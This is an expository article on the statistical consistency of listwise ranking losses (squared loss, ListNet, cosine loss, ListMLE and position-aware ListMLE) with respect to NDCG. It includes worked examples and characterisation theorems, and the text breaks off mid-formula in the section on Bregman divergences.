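# Statistical consistency of listwise surrogate losses with respect to NDCG

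## What do NDCG, surrogate loss and consistency mean?

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) measures how well a system has ordered a list of items. It is most familiar from web search, where an annotator grades the candidate pages for a query by relevance and the search engine ranks the pages. NDCG combines the grades and the ranking into one score between 0 and 1. Mistakes near the top of the list lower the score more than mistakes near the bottom. Recommender systems also use NDCG, and more recently researchers have applied it to language models, where the items are several graded answers to one prompt.

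A ranking model usually gives each item a numerical score and sorts the items by score. Gradient descent, the standard way to train such a model, does not work on NDCG itself, so practitioners minimise a surrogate loss, which is another function of the scores, and hope that NDCG rises as the loss falls. A surrogate is consistent with NDCG if minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data, leads to the ranking with the best NDCG. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011) were surprised to find, in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, that several commonly used losses are not consistent.

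### The metric

Take a list of $m$ items. Item $i$ has a label $r_i$, a whole number that records its relevance or quality: 0 for a useless page, say, and 3 for an excellent one. The gain $G(r_i) = 2^{r_i} - 1$ stretches this scale, so that the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1, 3 and 7. The discount $d(k) = 1/\log_2(1+k)$ is the weight of rank $k$. It equals 1 at the top of the list, then 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43, on the reasoning that a user is less likely to look at an item the lower it stands. Write $\sigma(i)$ for the rank of item $i$. The discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up gain times discount:

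$$\mathrm{DCG}(\sigma, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} G(r_i)\, d(\sigma(i)).$$

A list with five excellent pages can reach a much higher DCG than a list with one mediocre page, however well the engine orders the second. NDCG removes this difference by dividing by the ideal DCG, $N(r)$, which is the largest DCG that any ordering of the same list could reach:

$$\mathrm{NDCG}(\sigma, r) = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}(\sigma, r)}{N(r)}, \qquad N(r) = \max_{\sigma'} \mathrm{DCG}(\sigma', r).$$

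*Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback* (Chaudhuri and Tewari, 2016) gives these formulas. Some other papers use the natural logarithm, which changes DCG but not NDCG, because the constant factor cancels in the division. Some set the discount to zero below rank $k$ and call the result NDCG@k. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) allows any increasing gain and any decreasing discount, and the derivation below needs nothing more specific. If every label in the list is 0, the ideal DCG is 0 and NDCG is undefined. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) assumes $N(r) > 0$, which rules out this case.

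Suppose four items A, B, C and D have the labels 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a model ranks them B, A, D, C.

| Item | Label | Gain | Rank | Discount | Gain × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| A | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.63 | 4.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The DCG is 7.85. The ideal order A, B, C, D would give 7 + 1.89 + 0.5 + 0 = 9.39, so the NDCG is about 0.84.

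The worst possible order of these items, D, C, B, A, still has an NDCG of 0.55, so the usable range is much narrower than 0 to 1, and in long lists it can shrink to almost nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, proved that with the logarithmic discount, the NDCG of every ranking function tends to 1 as the number of items grows, for items drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They also proved that, under a mild smoothness condition, NDCG can still distinguish between substantially different ranking functions. A gap of 0.01 may therefore matter much more in some settings than in others.

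### Why training needs a surrogate

Give the four items the scores 2.1 for B, 1.9 for A, 0.4 for D and 0.3 for C, which produce the ranking in the table. Now raise A's score. At 1.95 the order is the same, and so is the NDCG. At 2.09, still the same. Once A passes 2.1 it overtakes B, and the NDCG jumps from 0.84 to 0.99. (At exactly 2.1 the two items tie. The usual convention breaks ties at random and averages, which gives 0.91.)

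NDCG depends on the scores only through the order they give the items, so it stays constant as long as no two items change places. Its derivative with respect to any score is therefore zero wherever there are no ties, and NDCG jumps at ties where swapping the items changes its value. *NeuralNDCG* (Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, 2021) describes the derivatives of such metrics as "either undefined or zero everywhere". Gradient descent uses the derivative to find which change in a model's parameters improves the objective, so it can't optimize NDCG directly.

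A surrogate loss $\varphi(s, r)$ takes the vector of scores $s = (s_1, \dots, s_m)$ and the labels and returns a number that does respond to small changes in the scores. A listwise loss computes this number from the scores of the whole list at once. The method ListNet is a much-cited example. It turns the labels into probabilities with the softmax function, $P_i(r) = e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$, does the same to the scores, and uses the cross-entropy between the two:

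$$\varphi(s, r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} P_i(r) \log P_i(s).$$

Raising A's score from 1.9 to 1.95 lowers this loss slightly, even though the ranking doesn't change. The loss is smooth, and minimizing it for a single list with known labels puts the items in the right order. Neither property guarantees that minimizing the loss gives the best ranking when the labels are uncertain.

### Consistency

Labels are usually uncertain. Two annotators may grade the same page differently, and two people who type the same query may want different things. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, point to a long line of psychological work on how inconsistently people assign numbers to several objects. The theory therefore treats the label vector $r$ as random. Fix a query $x$ and its items, and let $p$ be the probability distribution of $r$ given that query. The expected surrogate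 loss and the expected NDCG of a score vector $s$ are

$$L(s, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}\,[\varphi(s, r)], \qquad V(s, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}\,[\mathrm{NDCG}(s, r)],$$

where $\mathrm{NDCG}(s, r)$ is the NDCG of the ranking that $s$ induces. Regret is the distance from the best achievable value. The surrogate regret of $s$ is $L(s, p)$ minus the lowest value that any score vector can approach, and the NDCG regret is the highest achievable $V$ minus $V(s, p)$.

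If each query had one fixed label vector, the best ranking would sort the items by label, and minimizing any loss whose minimum puts higher labels above lower ones would produce that ranking. When labels are uncertain, the loss is averaged over conflicting label vectors. Two losses that produce the same ranking for each label vector alone may produce different rankings when averaged over several.

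There are two ways to state what a good surrogate should do. One concerns whole scoring functions. A scoring function $f$ maps each query to a score vector; let $L(f)$ and $V(f)$ be its expected loss and expected NDCG, averaged over queries as well as labels. The surrogate is consistent with NDCG if, for every distribution of the data and every sequence of scoring functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$,

$$L(f_k) \to \inf_f L(f) \quad \text{implies} \quad V(f_k) \to \sup_f V(f).$$

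The definition uses a sequence because some losses have no minimiser. Such a loss approaches its infimum only as the scores go to infinity, so training can get closer to that value but never reach it.

The other statement concerns one query at a time. It requires that for every label distribution $p$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that every score vector with surrogate regret below $\delta$ has NDCG regret below $\varepsilon$. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari call this condition calibration in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, and use Ingo Steinwart's earlier theorem that it is equivalent to the limit over sequences. "Calibration" and "consistency" can therefore be used as synonyms.

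The equivalence is easiest to see when the set of queries is countable. The average surrogate regret is a weighted sum of non-negative regrets, one per query. If it goes to zero, so does the surrogate regret on every query with positive probability, and the one-query condition then implies that the NDCG regret goes to zero too. Conversely, suppose the condition fails for some $p$. Then, for a data source with a single query whose labels follow $p$, there are score vectors whose surrogate loss gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value while their NDCG stays at least a fixed distance below the best. One such label distribution makes a loss inconsistent, which is why so many negative results in this field consist of one small worked example.

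Both statements compare a scoring function with the best of all measurable scoring functions (measurability is a technical condition). These functions may assign any real scores, chosen separately for every list, so an item's score may depend on which other items are in the list. Duchi and colleagues use this freedom to split the best achievable risk into separate minimisations, one for each query. Without this freedom, nobody could study a single label distribution on its own.

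A trained model has less freedom because one set of parameters has to produce the scores for all queries. It also learns from finite data. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) notes that consistency can therefore have limited practical implications, and points to a refinement called $\mathcal{H}$-consistency, which accounts for the set $\mathcal{H}$ of functions available to the learner. Consistency is best read as a minimum requirement. It doesn't guarantee a good ranker when there is little data, but without it a loss can lead to the wrong ranking however much data there is.

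### The ranking that NDCG rates best

To test a loss one has to know which ranking it ought to find. For NDCG the answer is short. Write out the expected NDCG of a ranking $\sigma$ and exchange the sum and the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{NDCG}(\sigma, r)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{G(r_i)}{N(r)}\, d(\sigma(i))\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\, d(\sigma(i)), \qquad g_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{G(r_i)}{N(r)}\right].$$

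The exchange works because the discount depends only on the ranking, and the normalised gain $G(r_i)/N(r)$ depends only on the labels. The label distribution therefore affects the expected NDCG only through $m$ fixed numbers, the expected normalised gains $g_1, \dots, g_m$.

What remains is to pair these numbers with the discounts so that the sum of products is as large as possible. By the rearrangement inequality, the largest number should go with the largest discount, the second largest with the second, and so on down the list. A swap shows why. Suppose item $i$ stands at rank $a$ and item $j$ at a lower rank $b$, although $g_j > g_i$. Exchanging them changes the expected NDCG by

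$$(d(a) - d(b))\,(g_j - g_i),$$

which is positive, since the discount falls with rank. So no ranking with such a pair is optimal. **The rankings that maximise expected NDCG are exactly those that sort the items by $\mathbb{E}[G(r_i)/N(r)]$, from largest to smallest.** Items with equal values may stand in either order, and for NDCG@k the order below rank $k$ is irrelevant.

The same argument without the division gives the rule for DCG: sort by the expected gain $\mathbb{E}[G(r_i)]$. Cossock and Zhang proved this rule with the same kind of swap in *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*. Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues (2011) observe in *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision* that the rule carries over to NDCG because normalising amounts to changing the values of the relevance scores.

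The change can reverse the order, though. Suppose two items, A and B, have labels 2 and 0 with probability 0.6, and labels 0 and 3 with probability 0.4. The expected gains are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for A and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for B, so putting B first maximises expected DCG. The ideal DCG is 3 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the relevant item has a normalised gain of 1 in each case. The expected normalised gains are then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so putting A first maximises expected NDCG, at 0.85 against 0.78 for B first. The orders differ because the second case has more weight in expected DCG due to its larger gain, whereas NDCG has a maximum of 1 in both cases, so the more probable case determines the order.

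The two rules agree whenever the ideal DCG is the same for every label vector that can occur. This happens, for example, when annotators always assign the same set of grades and disagree only about which item gets which grade. Otherwise the rules can differ, because the normalised gain of each item depends on the labels of all the others through the divisor $N(r)$.

The sorting rule turns the one-query condition into a concrete test. A list has only finitely many orderings, so a suboptimal one falls short of the best by at least some fixed amount, and there is no need to track $\varepsilon$. A score vector is correct for $p$ if $s_i > s_j$ whenever $g_i > g_j$, so a tie between two items with different $g$ is incorrect. Duchi and colleagues state that a surrogate is consistent with NDCG if and only if, for every $p$, the expected loss of the incorrect score vectors stays a positive distance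 above the lowest possible expected loss. The test constrains only the order of the scores, so a loss may distort the expected normalised gains in any way that never reverses or merges two that differ.

### Log-ratio scores

In language-model training the query is a prompt $x$, the items are responses $y$, and the score often comes from the model's own probabilities. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training, the policy, gives to a response, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability under a fixed reference policy, typically the same model before preference training. The log-ratio score is

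$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The log-ratio can be treated as a score because of an older training objective, which maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) from the reference. The best policy for that objective multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives, as in *GReF* (2025), the log-ratio score plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. The difference between two responses' log-ratio scores is therefore the difference between their rewards. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this identity. As *Statistical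 Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, DPO passes the difference of two log-ratio scores through the logistic function and uses the result as the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) extends this from pairs to lists, training on several ranked responses at a time with a differentiable approximation of NDCG. These responses have labels and scores, just as web pages do, but their scores come from probabilities that must sum to one over all possible responses, whereas the classical definition of consistency assumes that scores can take any values.

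## Which common listwise losses are inconsistent with NDCG?

Squared loss, ListNet, the cosine loss and ListMLE are all inconsistent with NDCG. For the first three, the scores that minimise the expected loss have a closed form, and a short calculation shows that they do not always sort the items by expected normalised gain. ListMLE has no such closed form in general, but small examples show that it is also inconsistent.

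### Squared loss, ListNet and the cosine loss

The simplest of these losses fits each score to the gain of its item:

$$\varphi_{\mathrm{sq}}(s, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(s_i - G(r_i)\big)^2.$$

The mean of a random quantity minimises the expected squared distance to it, so the best scores are $s_i = \mathbb{E}[G(r_i)]$. They give the DCG-optimal order, which need not be the NDCG-optimal one. (Strictly speaking this is a pointwise loss, because it treats each item separately. Chaudhuri and Tewari write it with the labels in place of the gains, and the best scores are then the expected labels.)

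In ListNet's cross-entropy only the softmax of the labels, $P(r)$, is random, so the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi_{\mathrm{LN}}(s, r)] = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}[P_i(r)] \log P_i(s).$$

A cross-entropy with a fixed target is smallest when the two distributions are equal. The best scores are therefore $\log \mathbb{E}[P_i(r)]$ plus any constant, and they sort the items by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}\right].$$

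This resembles the expected normalised gain, but the numerator is $e^{r_i}$ instead of $2^{r_i} - 1$, and the denominator is a sum of exponentials instead of the ideal DCG. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2021) uses the target $(2^{r_i} - \gamma_i) / \sum_j (2^{r_j} - \gamma_j)$, with each $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1. When every $\gamma_i$ is 1, the numerator is the item's gain, but the denominator is the sum of the gains in the list, not the ideal DCG.

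The cosine loss comes from a method called RankCosine. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, give it as

$$\varphi_{\cos}(s, r) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\psi(r) \cdot s}{\|\psi(r)\|\,\|s\|}\right),$$

where $\psi$ turns the labels into target scores in the same order. The loss depends on the angle between the scores and the targets. If the targets are the gains, the expected loss is smallest when $s$ points in the direction of the average of $G(r)/\|G(r)\|$. The items then stand in order of $\mathbb{E}[G(r_i)/\|G(r)\|]$, so the divisor here is the Euclidean length of the gain vector.

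According to Chaudhuri and Tewari, Ravikumar and colleagues proved in 2011 that squared loss, the hinge loss of RankSVM and a modified form of ListNet's cross-entropy are inconsistent with NDCG. RankSVM is a pairwise method that penalises an item for not outscoring a less relevant one by at least 1. In *Position-Aware ListMLE*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues credit the 2011 paper with proofs that ListNet and RankCosine are inconsistent.

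### A three-item example

Suppose a share $p$ of the people who type an ambiguous query want only page 1, and the rest want only pages 2 and 3. The labels are then $(1, 0, 0)$ with probability $p$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ with probability $1 - p$. The gains equal the labels, since $2^0 - 1 = 0$ and $2^1 - 1 = 1$.

The ideal DCG is 1 for the first label vector and $1 + 0.631 = 1.631$ for the second. The expected normalised gain is $p$ for item 1 and $(1-p)/1.631$ for each of items 2 and 3. So the best ranking puts item 1 first when $p > 0.380$ and last when $p < 0.380$.

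The losses above lead to the same comparison with different divisors. Write $c_1$ for a loss's divisor on $(1, 0, 0)$ and $c_2$ for its divisor on $(0, 1, 1)$. Item 1 gets the highest score when $p/c_1 > (1-p)/c_2$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}.$$

The same argument applies to ListNet, whose numerators are 1 and $e$ instead of 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every numerator lowers all three items' values equally, so their order doesn't change. The numerators are then 0 and $e - 1$, and the common factor $e - 1$ doesn't affect the order either.

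| What decides the order | Divisor | On (1,0,0) | On (0,1,1) | Item 1 first when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | ideal DCG | 1 | 1.631 | 0.380 |
| Squared loss on raw gains | none | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| ListNet, softmax labels | sum of $e^{r_j}$ | 4.718 | 6.437 | 0.423 |
| Cosine loss on gains | Euclidean length | 1 | 1.414 | 0.414 |
| Cross-entropy, gains over their sum | sum of gains | 1 | 2 | 0.333 |

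Whenever $p$ lies between a loss's threshold and 0.380, minimising that loss perfectly gives the wrong ranking, which lowers expected NDCG. The order 1, 2, 3 has an NDCG of 1 for the first label vector and $(0.631 + 0.5)/1.631 = 0.693$ for the second. The order 2, 3, 1 has an NDCG of 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second.

At $p = 0.35$, cross-entropy with gains divided by their sum leads to the order 1, 2, 3, with an expected NDCG of $0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.693 = 0.801$. The order 2, 3, 1 reaches $0.175 + 0.65 = 0.825$. At $p = 0.45$, squared loss makes the opposite error. It leads to 2, 3, 1, with an expected NDCG of 0.775, while 1, 2, 3 reaches 0.831. At $p = 0.40$, squared loss, ListNet and the cosine loss all lead to 2, 3, 1 and lose 0.016 in expected NDCG.

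The gap grows with the distance from 0.380, so in this example it can reach almost 0.10 for squared loss (just below $p = 0.5$) and at most 0.04 for cross-entropy over the sum. These gaps are modest, but more data doesn't remove them because it only brings the scores closer to the wrong minimiser.

These losses are inconsistent with NDCG because they don't divide each label vector's gains by that vector's ideal DCG before averaging. Squared loss averages the raw gains, and dividing all the averages by one number afterwards doesn't change their order. ListNet and the cosine loss do divide before averaging, but ListNet divides by the sum of the gains and the cosine loss by their Euclidean length. Each loss therefore weights every label vector by one over its divisor. With binary labels and one, two or three relevant items, the ideal DCG is 1, 1.63 and 2.13, the sum of gains is 1, 2 and 3, and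 the Euclidean length is 1, 1.41 and 1.73, so neither divisor is proportional to the ideal DCG. The known repairs are based on dividing the gains by the ideal DCG before they enter the loss.

ListNet also has a problem with long lists. An item with label 0 adds $e^0 = 1$ to its divisor and nothing to the ideal DCG. Adding 97 pages with label 0 to the example changes the two divisors to 101.7 and 103.4, which are nearly equal. ListNet's threshold rises from 0.423 to 0.496, while the NDCG threshold stays at 0.380. With many irrelevant items, softmax over labels therefore has almost the same effect as no normalisation. The modified cross-entropy of Chaudhuri and Tewari removes the softmax denominators, so its best scores satisfy $e^{s_i} = \mathbb{E}[e^{r_i}]$ and its threshold is exactly 0.5. The RankSVM hinge loss has the same threshold.

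Bruch points to two settings in which the divisors do no harm. In the first, each query gets a single click, so the ideal DCG and the sum of gains are both always 1. In the second, no query repeats, as in datasets with one set of graded judgments per query, so each query has a single label vector and there is nothing to average. The first condition is a restriction on the data that someone can check. The second is less reassuring, because a model with shared parameters gives similar scores to similar queries, so conflicting labels on near-identical queries affect it much as conflicting labels on one query would.

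### ListMLE and the zero-one loss

ListMLE trains on an ordering of the items instead of on numerical targets. Write $\tau(k)$ for the item at rank $k$ in the order given by the labels. The Plackett–Luce model builds a random ranking from the top down: it draws the first item with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$, then the second from the items that remain, and so on. ListMLE is the negative log-likelihood of the label order under this model:

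$$\varphi_{\mathrm{MLE}}(s, \tau) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \frac{e^{s_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{l=k}^{m} e^{s_{\tau(l)}}}.$$

Graded labels often tie, and the loss then needs some rule for choosing $\tau$. Breaking ties at random in the three-item example makes items 2 and 3 interchangeable, so the best scores for them are equal. Set both to 0 and call item 1's score $t$. The expected loss is, up to a constant,

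$$-p\,t + \log(e^t + 2) + (1-p)\log(e^t + 1).$$

Its slope at $t = 0$ is $-p + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{3}{2}p$. The function is convex, so its minimum lies at a positive $t$ exactly when this slope is negative, that is, when $p > 5/9 \approx 0.556$. This threshold is further from 0.380 than any in the table. At $p = 0.55$, ListMLE still puts item 1 last, which gives an expected NDCG of 0.725, although 0.862 is possible.

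One might blame the tie-breaking. A two-item example without ties shows that the problem is deeper. In the first case the labels are $(1, 0)$ with probability 0.4 and $(0, 1)$ with probability 0.6. The expected normalised gains are 0.4 and 0.6, so item 2 should come first. In the second case the labels are $(1, 0)$ with probability 0.4 and $(1, 2)$ with probability 0.6. The vector $(1, 2)$ has gains 1 and 3 and an ideal DCG of 3.63, so the expected normalised gains are

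$$g_1 = 0.4 + 0.6 \times \frac{1}{3.63} = 0.565, \qquad g_2 = 0.6 \times \frac{3}{3.63} = 0.496,$$

and item 1 should come first. But the label order is the same in both cases: item 1 leads with probability 0.4 and item 2 with probability 0.6. A loss that depends only on the order of the labels has the same expected value in both cases for every score vector, and hence the same minimisers. Scores that are right for one case are wrong for the other. **No loss that uses only the order of the labels can be consistent with NDCG when the grades vary freely.**

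When Xia and colleagues introduced ListMLE, they proved it consistent with the permutation zero-one loss rather than NDCG. This loss is 0 if the predicted ranking matches the observed one exactly and 1 otherwise, so the best ranking is the single most probable permutation. Swapping the last two of a hundred items incurs the same loss as reversing the whole list, and the loss does not depend on the size of the gains. Xia and colleagues acknowledged that real applications may need position-dependent losses and left those to future work.

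In the three-item example, the most probable permutations start with item 1 when $p$ exceeds 0.5. At $p = 0.45$, the orders 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 each have probability 0.275, while each order that starts with item 1 has probability 0.225. A method that minimised the zero-one loss would therefore choose one of the two more probable orders and get an expected NDCG of 0.775 instead of 0.831.

Xia and colleagues' theorem on zero-one consistency covers ListMLE, the cosine loss and the cross-entropy loss, but only for order-preserving label distributions. A distribution is order-preserving for items $i$ and $j$ if every permutation with $i$ above $j$ is more probable than the same permutation with the two exchanged. The theorem requires this for a chain of pairs that links all the items. The three-item example violates this condition, and at $p = 0.52$ ListMLE also misses the zero-one optimum, because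 the most probable permutations start with item 1 but ListMLE ranks item 1 first only when $p$ is above 5/9.

In *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking*, Xia, Liu and Li considered only the top of the list. They defined a top-$k$ zero-one loss, which is 0 when the first $k$ positions match the observed ranking exactly, and adapted ListMLE to it by keeping only the first $k$ factors of its product. They found that as $k$ shrinks, the condition on the label distribution gets weaker and the condition on the surrogate gets stricter, so a loss that works for whole permutations may fail for the top positions.

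Their illustration has three possible orders: 1, 2, 3 with some probability, and 2, 1, 3 and 3, 2, 1 with a slightly smaller probability each, for example 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Item 1 is the most likely to be on top, yet ListMLE gives item 2 the highest score because item 2 is never last. NDCG also favors item 2. If the three ranks carry the labels 2, 1 and 0, with gains 3, 1 and 0, the expected gain is 1.35 for item 1 and 1.66 for item 2. The ideal DCG is the same for all three orders, so ranking by expected gain maximizes expected NDCG. Making the loss consistent with the top-1 criterion would therefore move it away from NDCG in this example.

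The full and top-1 versions of ListMLE also err in opposite directions on the ambiguous query. The top-1 version coincides with cross-entropy on gains divided by their sum, so its threshold is 1/3, which is below the correct value of 0.380. The full version's threshold is above 0.380.

### Does position-aware ListMLE come closer?

Lan and colleagues start from a complaint about how ListMLE treats positions. They take five items with gains 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 and two imperfect models. The first model swaps the top two items and the second reverses the bottom three. ListMLE assigns a lower loss to the first model (3.2 against 4.7), although NDCG is 0.87 for the first and 0.99 for the second. Their remedy is to weight the factors of the likelihood by a decreasing function $\alpha$ of the rank:

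$$\varphi_{\alpha}(s, \tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha(k)\left(-s_{\tau(k)} + \log \sum_{l=k}^{m} e^{s_{\tau(l)}}\right).$$

They show that this reverses the preference if $\alpha(1)$ is large enough compared with the other weights. For practical use they recommend $\alpha(k) = 2^{m-k} - 1$, which gives 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0 for five items. These weights are not steep enough to correct the order in their own example, where the loss is still lower for the first model (27.8) than for the second (29.2).

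The five-item example is about the errors of imperfect models, not consistency. For a single fixed order, plain ListMLE also approaches its lowest value only when the scores are in the right order.

The consistency theorem for the weighted loss concerns a weighted count of misordered pairs and assumes that the label distribution is rank-differentiable. Lan, Guo and colleagues introduced this assumption in *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space*. Under it, whenever item $i$ should rank above item $j$, swapping their labels in a label vector $r$ with $r_i > r_j$ never gives a more probable vector, and gives a less probable one for at least one such $r$.

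This removes exactly the difficulty that makes NDCG hard. The vectors $r$ and $r'$ contain the same grades, so they have the same ideal DCG, and pairing them up gives

$$g_i - g_j = \sum_{r:\, r_i > r_j} \big(P(r) - P(r')\big)\,\frac{G(r_i) - G(r_j)}{N(r)} > 0.$$

The sign doesn't depend on the divisor, as long as exchanging two labels leaves the divisor unchanged. This holds for the sum of gains, the Euclidean length and ListNet's sum of exponentials, and also when there is no divisor. Squared loss, ListNet and the cosine loss therefore also find the NDCG-optimal order under this assumption. The paper that introduced the assumption used it to prove that ordinary pairwise losses, including those of RankSVM, RankBoost and RankNet, are consistent with the weighted pair count. That result provides no reason to choose the position-aware loss over any of these. The ambiguous query violates the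 assumption. Item 1 has a higher label than item 2 in $(1, 0, 0)$ and a lower one in $(0, 1, 1)$, but exchanging the two labels gives $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, which both have probability zero.

The pair count is also only loosely related to NDCG. Lan and colleagues show that, for fixed labels, a pair count weighted by differences in gain ranks the possible orderings in the same way as sharp-NDCG, their name for a variant of NDCG whose discount is $m$ minus the rank. The normaliser doesn't affect this ranking because it is constant for fixed labels, but it matters when one averages over different sets of labels. In a list of 700 items, the new discount is much flatter at the top than the logarithmic one, although they describe it as sharper. Rank 2 gets 99.9% of the weight of rank 1, compared with 63% under the logarithmic discount.

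Without the assumption, the two-item example rules out consistency for the weighted loss too, because its weights depend on rank and not on the grades. In small cases, though, the weighted loss comes closer to NDCG than plain ListMLE does. For the ambiguous query with weights 3, 1 and 0, the same slope calculation gives a threshold of $3/7 \approx 0.429$, compared with 0.556 for plain ListMLE and 0.380 for NDCG. A second weight of about 0.15 times the first would match NDCG's threshold exactly, but only for this pair of label vectors.

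A fairer test uses complete rankings as labels, as the method was designed to do. Suppose the order is 1, 2, 3 with probability $p$ and 2, 3, 1 otherwise, and the items in each order have gains 3, 1 and 0. The NDCG-optimal ranking puts item 1 above item 2 when $p$ exceeds 0.6. The loss-minimizing scores of these two items are equal at $p = 0.575$ for the weighted loss and $p = 0.692$ for ListMLE. The weighted loss is again closer to the NDCG threshold, but this time its error is in the opposite direction.

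On two web-search datasets with a complete ranking for every query, Lan and colleagues measured NDCG@10 gains of 0.95% and 0.54% over ListMLE, and of 0.85% and 0.22% over ListNet. Each query has one fixed ranking, which a flexible enough model could also recover with plain ListMLE. The gains therefore probably come from changing which mistakes a limited model makes rather than from handling noisy labels better.

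## What makes a listwise loss consistent with NDCG?

A listwise loss is consistent with NDCG when minimising its expected value sorts the items by expected normalised gain. Dividing each label vector's gains by that vector's ideal DCG before computing the loss makes squared loss consistent. Cross-entropy needs more care because its targets no longer sum to one after this division.

### The characterisation theorem

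Write $g = (g_1, \dots, g_m)$ for the vector of expected normalised gains and $s^*(p)$ for the scores that minimise the expected loss under the label distribution $p$. Chaudhuri and Tewari restate a theorem of Ravikumar and colleagues: a surrogate is consistent with NDCG if and only if, for every $p$, there is an invertible, order-preserving map $h$ such that the unique minimiser is

$$s^*(p) = h(g).$$

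*Order-preserving* means that $h(g)_i > h(g)_j$ whenever $g_i > g_j$. The map may stretch or squeeze the values, as a logarithm does. It may break a tie between two items with equal $g$, since their order doesn't affect expected NDCG. But it must not create a tie, because a random tie-break would sometimes put the worse item first.

*Invertible* means that different vectors $g$ lead to different scores, so one could recover the expected normalised gains from the scores. Sorting doesn't require this, because scores that encode only each item's rank would also produce the right order.

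*Unique* means that each label distribution has exactly one best score vector. This is a restriction that the corresponding corollary of Duchi and colleagues does not need. The corollary only requires the expected loss of wrongly ordered scores to be bounded away from the lowest expected loss, and it involves neither a minimiser nor a map.

Softmax cross-entropy shows why the difference matters. Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so the minimisers form a line instead of a point. Fixing one score at 0 selects a single point on the line, but the map from $g$ to that point is still not invertible, because doubling every $g_i$ gives the same softmax probabilities. And if an item is certain to be irrelevant, its best score is $-\infty$, so no minimiser exists. A cross-entropy loss can still pass the test in the corollary, as the repaired version below does. The corollary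 is therefore the safer test, and the theorem is best read as describing losses with a single finite minimiser.

### Strong consistency and Bregman divergences

In the theorem as Chaudhuri and Tewari word it, the map $h$ may change with the label distribution. Consider the loss

$$\varphi(s, r) = N(r) \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(s_i - \frac{G(r_i)}{N(r)^2}\right)^2.$$

Its best scores are $g_i / \mathbb{E}[N(r)]$, which are always in the right order. Suppose one pair of items is certain to have labels $(1, 0)$ and another pair is certain to have labels $(2, 0)$. Both pairs have $g = (1, 0)$, but the best scores are $(1, 0)$ for the first pair and $(1/3, 0)$ for the second. The loss is consistent, although no single map $h$ works for every distribution.

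Ravikumar and colleagues also define a stronger notion, strong NDCG consistency, and characterise all the surrogates that satisfy it. As Wang and colleagues summarise the result, any such surrogate must be a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex, differentiable function $F$, this is

$$D_F(x \,\|\, y) = F(x) - F(y) - \langle \nabla F(y),\, x - y \rangle,$$

the gap at $x$ between $F$ and its tangent at $y$. It is zero only when $x = y$. With $F(x) = \sum_i x_i^2$ it is the squared distance. With $F(x) = \sum_i (x_i \log x_i - x_i)$ it is the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i \left(x_i \log (x_i/y_i) - x_i + y_i\right)$, which also applies to positive vectors that don't sum to one.

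What makes these divergences suitable is an identity that Acharyya, Koyejo and Ghosh, in *Learning to Rank With Bregman Divergences and Monotone Retargeting*, use for ranking. For a random vector $X$ with mean $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[D_F(X \,\|\, y)] = \mathbb{E}\,[D_F(X \,\|\, \mu)] + D_F(\mu \,\|\, y).$$

Only the last term depends on $y$, and it is smallest at $y = \mu$. The mean is therefore the best prediction for every choice of $F$. Now let $X$ be the normalised gains, whose mean is $g$, and let $h$ be a fixed invertible, order-preserving map. The loss

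$$\varphi(s, r) = D_F\!\left(\frac{G(r)}{N(r)} \,\Big\|\, h^{-1}(s)\right)$$

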